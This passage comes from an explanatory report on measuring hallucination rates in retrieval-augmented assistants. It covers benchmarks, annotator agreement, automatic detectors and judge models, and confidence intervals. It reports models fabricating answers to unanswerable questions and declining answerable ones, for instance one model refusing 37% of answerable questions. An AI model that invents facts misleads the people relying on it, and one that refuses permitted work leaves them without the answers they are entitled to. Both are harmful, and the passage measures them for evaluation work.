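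One protection is to use facts newer than the model. Thakur and colleagues did this, and also asked the models the 300 unanswerable questions without any documents. A model that often got them right had probably seen the later pages. A company can run this check on its own questions in an afternoon. The other protection is to invent the facts, as in RIKER.

### How RIKER works

RIKER stands for Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating. Test designers usually start from documents and have people find the answers in them. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, starts from the answers:

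1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and sums of money, and with the relationships among them.
2. Templates turn the records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, with varied wording and order. No language model takes part.
3. The program generates questions and takes the answers from the database. For a total or a count, it runs a database query.
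4. Each question tells the model how to format its answer, and the program compares the answer with the database.

RIKER generates documents for which the answers are known in advance, so it needs neither human annotators nor a judge model. The same sales agent may close a lease, write field reports and appear in a staff evaluation, so questions can span several documents, as they do in a real company. If the documents leak into training data, RIKER can generate new ones. However, every answer must be short and in a fixed form, so RIKER cannot check the extra claims in a longer reply.

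The questions have twelve levels, in three groups:

| Group | Example | Share of questions in the first study |
|---|---|---|
| One document (4 levels) | What is the monthly rent in this lease? | About 50% |
| Several documents (6 levels) | What is the total rent across this landlord's leases? | About 40% |
| Unanswerable (2 levels) | What is the pet deposit, in a lease with no pet clause? | About 10% |

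The other unanswerable level asks about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer must be an invention.

To see whether the results depended on the documents, Roig generated four collections and ran four models on each. The overall accuracy of the two best models varied by only 1.5 percentage points, but the weakest model's varied by 6.1. Fabrication rates varied more. Roig also wrote four sets of 150 unanswerable questions about a single collection, and Qwen3 235B's fabrication rate ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% across the sets.

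Hallucination rates are less reliable when measured on a small set of questions. The first study's shortest collection had 110 questions, of which only about 11 were unanswerable. Qwen3 Next 80B appeared to fabricate answers to 40.9% of those, which Roig attributed to the small number of questions. In the second study, which had many more questions, the same model's rate was 7%.

### What RIKER found

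That second study, from March 2026, covered 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four settings, which came to 172 billion tokens in all. The models received the whole collection in the prompt, at lengths of 32,000 tokens (about 80 pages), 128,000 tokens and 200,000 tokens. Roig tested only 11 of the models at 200,000 tokens.

At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions. Most other leading models had rates of 5% to 7%, and the median was about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, no model had a rate below 10%. The table shows how the effect of longer text varied between models.

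| Fabrication rate | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B fabricate at the same rate at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens one fabricates nearly seven times as often as the other. A company that tested only with short documents would miss this difference.

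The study also shows why a test needs unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of the questions about single documents, almost the same as GLM 4.5 Air. But it invented answers to about half of the unanswerable questions, compared with 3.4% for GLM 4.5 Air. On a test with only answerable questions, the two models would have scored about the same.

Roig varied the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, and developers often choose this setting for factual work. In Roig's tests, zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations of model, context length and hardware, but some higher temperature gave less fabrication in 53%. The differences were usually small. With long contexts, zero also made models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly. At 200,000 tokens, GLM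 4.7 did so in 2.59% of responses at zero and 0.05% at the highest temperature.

All the fabrication rates above are best cases, because Roig reports each model at whichever temperature and hardware gave it the lowest rate. A company wouldn't know the best temperature in advance. GLM 4.5 fabricated 1.88% of the time at the temperature that maximized its overall accuracy.

The artificial documents are a more serious limitation. They are all in English and contain no scanning errors, contradictions or inconsistent formatting, all of which are common in real contracts. The study had no search step and tested no proprietary models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Roig works for a company, Kamiwaza AI, and acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with another method. The comparisons between models and lengths are probably more reliable than the absolute rates, which could be quite different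 on a real company's files.

### Newer proprietary models

Sinha and McDonald's radiology test, from October 2026, partly fills the gap. Claude Opus 5 answered 16.2% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 15.6%. Across all 13 models, the rate ranged from 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 26.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. The test had only 154 unanswerable questions, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5 is wide, from 9.3% to 24.5%, and the ranking of the better models is unreliable.

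The radiology test and RIKER capture different kinds of error, so their results don't show that Claude Opus 5 fabricates more than GLM 4.5. The radiology test required models to copy their answers word for word from the report, so a wrong answer is usually a real phrase that doesn't answer the question. In RIKER, a wrong answer may be a rent for a lease that doesn't exist. The radiology questions are also harder to classify. One report describes a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed, and the question is about gallbladder stones. Quoting the sentence about the bile duct is a mistake, but a far more understandable one than inventing a rent.

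Sinha and McDonald also report how often each model declined a question it could have answered. The rate was 12.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the fewest false answers, and 5.7% for Claude Opus 5.

### The abilities a test should cover

RIKER's questions mostly involve finding, counting and adding up facts. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of five abilities, drawn from practical uses of RAG. The table illustrates them with questions about the supplier.

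| Ability | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Combine facts from several passages | How do this supplier's notice period and charges compare with another's? |
| Reasoning | Calculate, or draw a conclusion that no passage states | What will we pay during the notice period? |
| Logic | Match different wordings, or apply a range or category | Is ten weeks' notice enough? |
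| Table | Read a value from a table | What is the monthly charge for support? |
| Abstention | Decline when the evidence is missing, contradictory or cut off | What is the limit on the supplier's liability? |

Itai and colleagues wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about fictional companies and products, and later translated them into English. Each question came with at least eight passages in random order, some relevant and others only similar. The researchers then removed the relevant passages to make the same 54 questions unanswerable. Any company can easily copy this method, which directly tests whether a model's answer depends on the evidence. Six more questions had contradictory or incomplete passages, for a total of 114. Many of the questions combine two abilities, such as reasoning from a figure in a table.

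GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 87.2%. The separate scores are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best abstention score in English, 96.7%, but it also declined 37% of the English questions it could have answered. Nearly all models failed when a large table was split across several passages in shuffled order, even though each piece kept its column headings. This matters for long price lists, which a RAG system will split in the same way.

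LIT-RAGBench is more useful as a checklist for a company's own test than as a ranking of models. It is too small to distinguish between models with similar scores. For example, it has only three questions with contradictory documents, although contradictions are routine in business because contracts get amended. The models it tested are also no longer new.

### How the mix of questions drives the rate

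More than half of the questions in LIT-RAGBench are unanswerable, against about a tenth in the first RIKER study. This difference alone would give the same system very different hallucination rates. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, a is the share of answerable questions that get a hallucinated answer, and f is the fabrication rate, then

overall rate = (1 − u) × a + u × f

If a system is wrong on 5% of answerable questions and 25% of unanswerable ones, its overall rate depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. When 10% are unanswerable, the rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. When 65% are, it is 0.35 × 5% + 0.65 × 25% = 18%. The table applies the same calculation to the mixes in this section, assuming the questions are equally hard.

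| Mix of questions | Unanswerable | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues' original questions | About 2% | 5.5% |
| First RIKER study | About 10% | 7% |
| RadQA | 25% | 10% |
| LIT-RAGBench | 53% | 15.5% |
| Worked example | 65% | 18% |

The system is identical in every row. A vendor who wanted a flattering figure could get one honestly, just by asking few unanswerable questions.

The share of unanswerable questions can also change which system looks better. Suppose a second, more cautious system is wrong on 10% of answerable questions but only 5% of unanswerable ones. If a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, it is wrong on 9.5% of the whole set, compared with 7% for the first system. If 65% are unanswerable, it is wrong on 6.75%, far below the first system's rate. The two systems have equal rates when a fifth of the questions are unanswerable.

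The right mix of answerable and unanswerable questions is therefore the one that the company's employees produce. The real examples suggest that anywhere from a few percent to a quarter of their questions could be unanswerable. An evaluator can estimate this share by checking whether the retrieved passages contain the answers to a random sample of logged questions. The test can include a much larger share of unanswerable questions, since a handful would give a very unreliable fabrication rate. The evaluator then reports a and f separately and uses the formula to combine them in the proportions found in the log.

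## Judging whether each claim is supported

Before an evaluator can calculate a or f, someone has to decide which answers contain hallucinations. People can do this by hand, and researchers use human labels to test the automatic methods. But labelling by hand is slow, and even careful annotators disagree and miss errors.

### Labelling by hand

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, and note which sentence each claim came from.
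2. Search the retrieved context for the passage that settles the claim.
3. Label the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted, and record the passage.
4. Have a second person label the same claims without seeing the first person's labels.
5. Compare the labels and settle the differences, by discussion or with a third reader.

Unsupported claims take the longest to judge because an annotator has to read the entire context before concluding that nothing in it bears on the claim. For other claims, the annotator can often stop at the passage that confirms or contradicts the claim. Recording that passage lets other people check the label. Yu and colleagues require evidence for every supported or contradicted claim, but not for unsupported ones.

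Suppose two annotators, Asha and Ben, label the supplier answer independently.

| Claim | Asha | Ben | Settled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice period is 60 days | Supported | Contradicted | Supported |
| Notice must be in writing | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The change dates from 2025 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| An exit fee of two months' charges applies | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
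| Notice by email is accepted | Contradicted | Unsupported | Contradicted |

Ben marked the 60 days as contradicted because the master agreement gives 90, and his instructions didn't include the rule that an amendment prevails over the master agreement. On the last claim, Ben reasoned that no passage mentions email, while Asha reasoned that requiring registered post rules out email. Asha's reading is better, but the hallucination rate is the same because both of their labels count as hallucinations.

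Asha and Ben gave identical labels to three of the five claims. If the only question is whether a claim is a hallucination, they agreed on four. Two people who labelled at random would sometimes agree too, so researchers often report a figure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person had assigned their labels at random, keeping the same number of each. Asha marked three claims as supported and two as hallucinations, while Ben marked two as supported and three as hallucinations. So pₑ = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and κ = (0.8 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five claims are far too few for a reliable figure, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

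### How well annotators agree

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six language models, in which people marked the hallucinations. About a third were answers to everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages. The rest were news summaries and descriptions of businesses. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source text and all six models' responses on one page, and marked the exact words at fault. In one case, the passage gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the time for the best ultrasound pictures, but a model's response gave 20 to 32 weeks. The annotators also classed each error as a conflict or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. They marked true but unsupported additions as hallucinations, and tagged them separately so that other researchers could exclude them.

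Two people labelled each response, and a third reviewed the responses on which they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked passages. The second figure is lower partly because two people can agree that a sentence is wrong but mark different words in it. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. In the final labels, 43% of responses contained hallucinations, and two people who each flagged 43% at random would agree about 51% of the time. On that assumption, 91.8% corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.83, which is good.

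But those labels were badly incomplete. According to Yu and colleagues, a later team relabelled 408 of the responses and marked 865 hallucinated passages, compared with 86 in the original labels. Some of that gap probably comes from a stricter reading of "unsupported", since oversight alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Yu and colleagues then relabelled all 2,675 responses in the test portion. They used a language model to flag 1,546 as possibly mislabelled, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the originals. High agreement between two annotators shows that they applied the same standard, but both may have missed the same error.

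Experts have these problems too. Most of the 11 people who labelled FaithBench, Bao and colleagues' collection of difficult summaries, specialized in hallucination detection. They also had software that highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning to whatever they selected. Still, their agreement could be as low as 0, no better than chance, before they discussed their differences. Discussion raised it to 0.75 on the clear cases, but only to 0.68 when harmless additions counted as consistent with the source. People may also agree after a discussion because one of them gives in, so Bao and colleagues encouraged annotators to keep labels they were confident in.

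Longer documents make claims harder to judge. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of answers whose source texts average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the second figure would have been about 92% or more, so annotators must have tended to make the same mistakes.

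To improve the labels, Chen and colleagues collected more votes. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, the researchers used a statistical model to identify and remove the least reliable annotators, and took three votes per sentence. A company could copy the first scheme with little extra work, because only disputed sentences need more than two votes.

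### Measuring a detector's errors

An automatic detector can miss a hallucination or flag a sound answer, and different measures capture these errors:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination.
- **Recall** is the share of answers with a hallucination that the detector flags.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.
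- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of sound answers that the detector leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of how well a program detects hallucinations. In RAGTruth, 29% of the question-answering responses contain a hallucination according to the original labels, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 71% of the time.

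### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a small model trained on examples to judge whether one text follows from another. It takes the source text and a statement as input and returns a number. The best known is Vectara's HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. Kolena's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) Score* describes the score as the probability that the statement is consistent with the source. Vectara suggests a cut-off of 0.5. The open version has only 110 million parameters, so it takes little computing power to run. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the company uses a stronger commercial version, HHEM-2.3, for its public ranking of models.

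A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which claim is wrong, or whether the source contradicts that claim or just doesn't mention it. The score may also stay above 0.5 when one claim is bad and several others are good. Yu and colleagues ran Vectara's classifier on the 408 relabelled responses. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 27%, so it missed almost three-quarters of the answers with hallucinations. On their larger relabelled set, its precision was 89% and its recall was 61%.

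Checking one claim at a time sometimes helps. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested the open HHEM both ways. On FaithBench, its balanced accuracy was 53% for whole summaries and 67% for separate claims. On summaries of meetings, the order was reversed, with 69% for whole summaries and 61% for claims. (HHEM had helped to select the difficult cases in FaithBench, which probably lowered its score there on whole summaries.)

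### Scores built from claims

Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, has a measure called faithfulness that automates the hand procedure. One prompt asks a language model to split the answer into claims, and another asks it to check each claim against the context. The score is

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The supplier answer scores 3/5, or 0.6, so the other 40% of its claims are hallucinations. The score depends on how the model splits the answer into claims. If it also lists "You can end the contract" as a claim, the score rises to 4/6, or 0.67, although the answer is the same. A refusal may contain no claims, in which case its score is undefined. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong date in a footnote lowers the score as much as an invented exit fee.

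Splitting a summary into claims does not always make a judge more accurate. On four sets of summaries, Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 73.0% with the Ragas prompt, which splits the summary, and 76.6% and 77.4% with two prompts that assess the whole summary at once.

Splitting an answer into claims helps much more with locating an error than with detecting that there is one. Yu and colleagues compared their own claim-by-claim system with a single prompt that asked the same model to mark the bad passages. The single prompt was only slightly worse at deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, with an F1 of 0.727 against 0.776 for the claim-by-claim system. It was much worse at marking the same words as the human annotators, scoring 0.081 against 0.404.

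Their system checks each claim twice. It first divides the context into overlapping windows of 25 sentences and compares the claim with each window, and a contradiction in any window outweighs support in another. It then checks the claim against the whole context. The second check matters for amended contracts. If the master agreement and the amendment fell in different windows, the first check would label "60 days" contradicted because of the old 90-day clause, and only the second check could correct that label.

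### Detectors that mark words

A token-level detector reads the context and the answer together and labels each token in the answer. Its output is the answer with suspect words highlighted. In the supplier answer, a good detector would highlight "an exit fee of two months' charges" and "by email". It would not show the clause about registered post, so a person would still have to look for the evidence.

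LettuceDetect, an open-source detector, is usually right when it flags a hallucination, but it misses many. On the larger relabelled set from Yu and colleagues, its precision was 91% and its recall 55%. On the 408 responses, its recall was only 23%. It was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, which left many hallucinations unmarked, and that may be why it misses similar ones.

### General models as judges

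A general language model can serve as a judge if you give it the context, the question and the answer, and ask whether the context supports the answer. This needs no training data, and the judge can quote its evidence. But its verdicts depend on the prompt, as the different averages for GPT-4o show.

In the early tests, judges flagged many answers that annotators had not marked as hallucinations. Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo caught 91% of the hallucinated answers to questions in RAGTruth, but only 33% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations according to the annotators. Chen and colleagues later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RAGTruth's questions and found a precision of 48%. The incomplete labels must explain part of this, because a correctly flagged hallucination counts as a false alarm if the annotators missed it. Although GPT-4o mini is a small and fairly weak model, the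 single prompt to it had a precision of 86% on the 408 relabelled responses, which include summaries.

Changing the judge can greatly change the measured rate. Yu and colleagues ran their system with GPT-4o mini as the judge and then with GLM-4.7, a stronger open-weight model. The last column shows how many answers each judge flagged for every 100 that people had labelled as hallucinated, calculated by dividing recall by precision and multiplying by 100.

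| Human labels | Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged per 100 hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 relabelled responses | GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.718 | 85 |
| 408 relabelled responses | GLM-4.7 | 0.808 | 0.983 | 122 |
| 2,675 relabelled responses | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.920 | 118 |
| 2,675 relabelled responses | GLM-4.7 | 0.663 | 0.992 | 150 |

The stronger model missed almost nothing but raised more false alarms. Replacing the judge halfway through a project would make the measured hallucination rate jump, even if the assistant had not changed.

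Model judges also have trouble assessing refusals. Cho and colleagues asked models to sort responses from K-FinHallu, their Korean financial test, into faithful answers, hallucinations, justified refusals and unjustified refusals. GPT-5 classified 97% of the faithful answers correctly but only 63% of the refusals. Proprietary models were good at spotting unjustified refusals but often treated justified ones as errors too. A judge that makes this mistake would penalize an assistant for correctly responding that the passages contain no limit on the supplier's liability.

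### Showing the judge human labels

Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge labeled examples. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, all with human labels. To assess one summary, FaithJudge puts the other nine in the prompt, with the hallucinated words marked. These marks indicate which details of the article models tend to get wrong.

With the model o3-mini as judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear, unwanted hallucinations (81%) and correctly passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). These rates average to a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 69% for o3-mini's best result without examples. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of 84 harmless additions, though the strict rule required it to flag them all. When Tamber and colleagues counted harmless and doubtful additions as hallucinations, balanced accuracy fell to 78%.

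The labelled examples also helped with question answering, raising o3-mini's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's questions from 82% to 85%. The gain is smaller than for the FaithBench summaries, perhaps because FaithBench contains only cases on which detectors had disagreed.

FaithJudge needs human labels for answers based on the same source text. A company can meet that requirement when it compares models on a fixed set of test questions and passages, but not when employees ask new questions, which have no labelled answers yet.

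### Comparing probabilities with and without the documents

Another approach needs neither a judge nor labelled training data. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, feeds the finished answer to a language model and records how probable the model finds each token. The model does this once with the retrieved passages in its prompt and once without them. For each sentence, the score is the average difference:

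gap = average over tokens t of [log p(t | with passages) − log p(t | without passages)]

A large gap between a sentence's probability with the passages and without them suggests that the sentence depends on them, while a small gap suggests that the model could have written it without them. The probability of "60 days" should fall sharply without the amendment, because it is then one guess among many. A sentence about an exit fee is about as plausible with the passages as without them.

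The method can wrongly flag a supported fact that the model could have stated without the passages, because the gap is small. It can also miss an invented detail if the passages make its topic more likely. A list of monthly charges, for example, might do this for an invented fee of two months' charges.

Bouke compared this method with trained classifiers and a judge on the same sentences, using AUC. AUC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen hallucinated sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

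| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

With a smaller model, the gap method needs about a forty-seventh of the judge's computing, but its AUC on RAGTruth falls to 0.717. MiniCheck is the better choice for most purposes, since it is far more accurate and needs less than twice as much computing as the gap method with the smaller model. It requires a separately trained model, though, which may not suit every subject or language. The short answers were hard for every method. Many answered medical research questions, and Bouke points out that a model can often answer such factual questions from memory.

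### Scores against human labels

The table gives the main results from the other tests. The tests use different data and measures, so scores can be safely compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench: difficult summaries | Balanced accuracy | FaithJudge with o3-mini 84%, o3-mini without examples 69%, open HHEM on separate claims 67% |
| TRIVIA+: answers from long texts | F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge 0.694, fine-tuned Mistral 7B 0.663 |
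| RAGTruth, relabelled by Yu and colleagues | F1 | Their claim-by-claim system with GPT-4o mini 0.845, Vectara's classifier 0.724, LettuceDetect 0.681 |
| K-FinHallu: Korean financial dialogues | F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.860, GPT-5 0.823, GPT-4o 0.733 |

K-FinHallu looks easier than TRIVIA+, and one reason may be that Cho and colleagues made most of its errors by having models alter faithful answers, whereas the errors in TRIVIA+ arose naturally. Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained a detector on HaluEval, an older test for which a model wrote wrong answers on request, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 there. The same kind of detector scored 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. K-FinHallu's errors are subtler than HaluEval's, but a detector's score on planted errors is still a doubtful guide to its performance on real ones.

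The RAGTruth result also calls for some caution because Yu and colleagues both built the winning system and relabelled the data. They reviewed only the labels that a language model disputed, so the new labels may be most complete for the errors that language models find easily.

Detectors are less accurate on long texts. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was about 0.72 for texts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.50. A typical company assistant would often exceed 5,000 characters, which is only about 800 words, because ten retrieved passages of 800 tokens each come to about 6,000 words.

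Specialist vocabulary also causes trouble. Cho and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model, and the larger ones missed fewer wrong numbers but were hardly better at noticing misused financial terms. Training helped more than size: after the researchers trained the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, on examples with written reasons, it classified 90% of responses correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-5. A company with unusual terminology might get similar results from such training, but the training examples came from the same process as the test, which may have raised the score.

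All the judge models in this table are outdated. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, o3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Current judges would probably score higher, but it is hard to predict by how much, because errors in the human labels limit the score that even a perfect judge could get.

### Shared blind spots

A judge model may make the same mistakes as the model it judges, since both learned from similar text. If an answer includes the unsupported claim that suppliers accept notice by email, the judge may make the same mistake and mark the claim as supported.

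The best evidence for this worry comes from Chen and colleagues. They had a model label the TRIVIA+ answers, and 75% of its labels were right. They then graded other detectors against those labels instead of the human ones. A judge that used the same basic prompt plus three examples had an F1 of 0.929 against the model's labels, but 0.692 against the human labels. Its score was inflated because it made many of the same errors as the labeling model. Random label errors had the opposite effect, lowering measured scores when the researchers changed 15% of the human labels.

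Cho and colleagues found a weaker hint of the same thing. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93% of the irrelevant answers that GPT-4o had written for the test, but only 68% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from its own family. However, Flash's irrelevant answers were subtler, using related facts from the same document, while GPT-4o's strayed to a different topic. For most other kinds of error, the difference in detection rates between the two models' answers was modest.

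There is also evidence that judges do not simply favour their own responses. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge 511 responses from each of those models, with labelled examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of responses that each judge flagged, calculated from the study's counts.

| Author of the responses | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
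| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

As judges, Llama ranked itself last, o3-mini ranked Gemini above itself, and Gemini ranked itself just behind o3-mini. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order but gave very different hallucination rates. For the same 511 responses from o3-mini, the rate was 5.7%, 12.5% or 18.4%, depending on the judge. A judge can therefore be good enough to choose between two assistants and still give a poor estimate of how often either one hallucinates.

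Taking a majority vote among the three judges helped a little, though it can't correct an error that most of them make. It beat o3-mini alone on three of four sets of responses but was worse on the question-answering set.

People also miss hallucinations, but not the same ones that models miss. Yu and colleagues used a language model to search for doubtful labels and found many hallucinations that the original annotators had not marked. This is a good reason to have a model find suspect claims and a person decide the disputed ones.

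### Checking the judge on a labelled sample

A company can address the judge's blind spots by testing it on answers that people have labelled. The annotators should work without seeing the judge's verdicts, because a confident explanation from a model could sway them. The sample should come from the company's own questions and documents, since a judge that does well on news summaries may do badly on leases.

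The sample has to include answers that the judge passed. If the judge flags 20 of 200 answers, reading those 20 gives its precision but can't reveal any hallucinations it missed, which would be among the other 180. If people can't read all 180, they can read a random selection and scale up the result. Refusals, long contexts and amended contracts are also worth adding deliberately, because judges are likely to make more mistakes on them. The evaluator should report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall figures.

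The sensible standard for a judge is how often people agree with one another, since no judge can agree with all the annotators if they disagree among themselves. When Cho and colleagues built their test, four human annotators and a model judge assessed whether planted errors were of the intended type. The annotators agreed with each other 85% of the time and with the model 77% of the time. The sample had only 40 items, so the gap is uncertain, but the method is easy to copy.

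The check is valid only for the judge model and prompt it was run with. A vendor may update the model behind a service, and the switch from GPT-4o mini to GLM-4.7 shows how much the results can change. An evaluator who keeps the labelled sample can rerun the check in minutes after each update and use the new precision and recall to correct the measured rate.

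## Calculating the rate and its margin of error

Suppose an evaluator asks the company's assistant 200 questions, and checkers find at least one hallucination in 36 of the 200 answers. The answer-level rate is 36/200, or 18%. Assume for now that the assistant answered every question and that the checkers made no mistakes.

Another 200 questions from the same employees would probably have given a slightly different count, perhaps 31 or 42. A confidence interval shows how large such differences could be. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the assistant's true rate.

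### The interval around 18%

The usual textbook interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of answers. Here it runs from 12.7% to 23.3%. It relies on an approximation that works for thousands of questions but not for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests for which they had set the true score themselves. With 100 questions, the textbook "95%" intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula is at its worst near zero. If none of 20 answers contains a hallucination, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though 20 answers had proved the assistant perfect.

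Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which NIST, the US standards institute, traces to a proposal of 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With no hallucinations in 20 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16.1%, which is much more sensible for such a short test. The table shows the Wilson interval for a rate of 18% in tests of three sizes.

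| Answers with a hallucination | 95% Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 100 | 11.7% to 26.7% | 15.0 points |
| 36 of 200 | 13.3% to 23.9% | 10.6 points |
| 180 of 1,000 | 15.7% to 20.5% | 4.8 points |

The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as many questions make it only about three times narrower. If a company accepts a rate of up to 15% and its assistant's measured rate is 18%, a test with 200 questions is too small to establish whether the true rate is above the limit, but 1,000 questions are just enough.

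### When the questions are not independent

The Wilson formula treats the 200 questions as independent. They aren't if the evaluator wrote ten questions about each of 20 contracts, because one badly scanned contract could spoil ten answers at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for the standard error (SE), the square-root term in the textbook formula:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))

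Here s is 1 for an answer with a hallucination and 0 for one without, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions about the same document. If the hallucinations are concentrated in a few contracts, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case, where either all ten answers about a contract contain a hallucination or none do, 200 questions give no more precise an estimate than 20 questions, one from each contract.

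Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary one on three public tests. If the ratio were 1.88 for the supplier assistant, its textbook interval would run from about 8% to 28%. Bowyer and colleagues say that even the corrected intervals are too narrow when the test is small, and they prefer a Bayesian model in which each document can have its own rate.

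The same problem affects claims, since 1,000 claims from 200 answers are not 1,000 independent observations. It also affects repeated runs, because asking the same 200 questions five times provides much less information than asking 1,000 different questions once. Repeats do remove some of the random variation in how a model words each answer. In Miller's worked example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that calculates these intervals from a table of test results.

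An evaluator can compare two versions of an assistant more precisely by testing both on the same questions and pairing their answers. Suppose a new prompt reduces the number of hallucinated answers from 36 to 24 out of 200. If the evaluator treats these as two separate tests, the results are compatible with anything from a 1-point increase in the hallucination rate to a 13-point fall. Now suppose 17 questions produced a hallucination under both prompts, 19 only under the old one and 7 only under the new one. Because many questions are hard for both versions, the difference within each question varies less, and pairing the answers narrows the interval for the improvement to between 1 and 11 points.

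### Claims and answers

An 18% rate means something quite different if it refers to claims. Suppose each claim has a probability c of being a hallucination, independently of the others, and an answer contains k claims. The answer is free of hallucinations only if all k claims are, so

answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If 4% of claims fail, 18.5% of five-claim answers (1 − 0.96⁵) contain at least one failure, as do 33.5% of ten-claim answers. If 18% of claims failed, 63% of five-claim answers would contain a failure. A vendor that reports a 4% failure rate per claim and a customer that measures 18% per answer may therefore be describing the same assistant.

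In practice, hallucinations are not independent. A model that misreads a clause may make three false claims about it in one answer, whereas three independent errors might have affected three answers. The formula then overstates the answer-level rate, by an amount that can be measured from real data.

### The Luxembourg legal study

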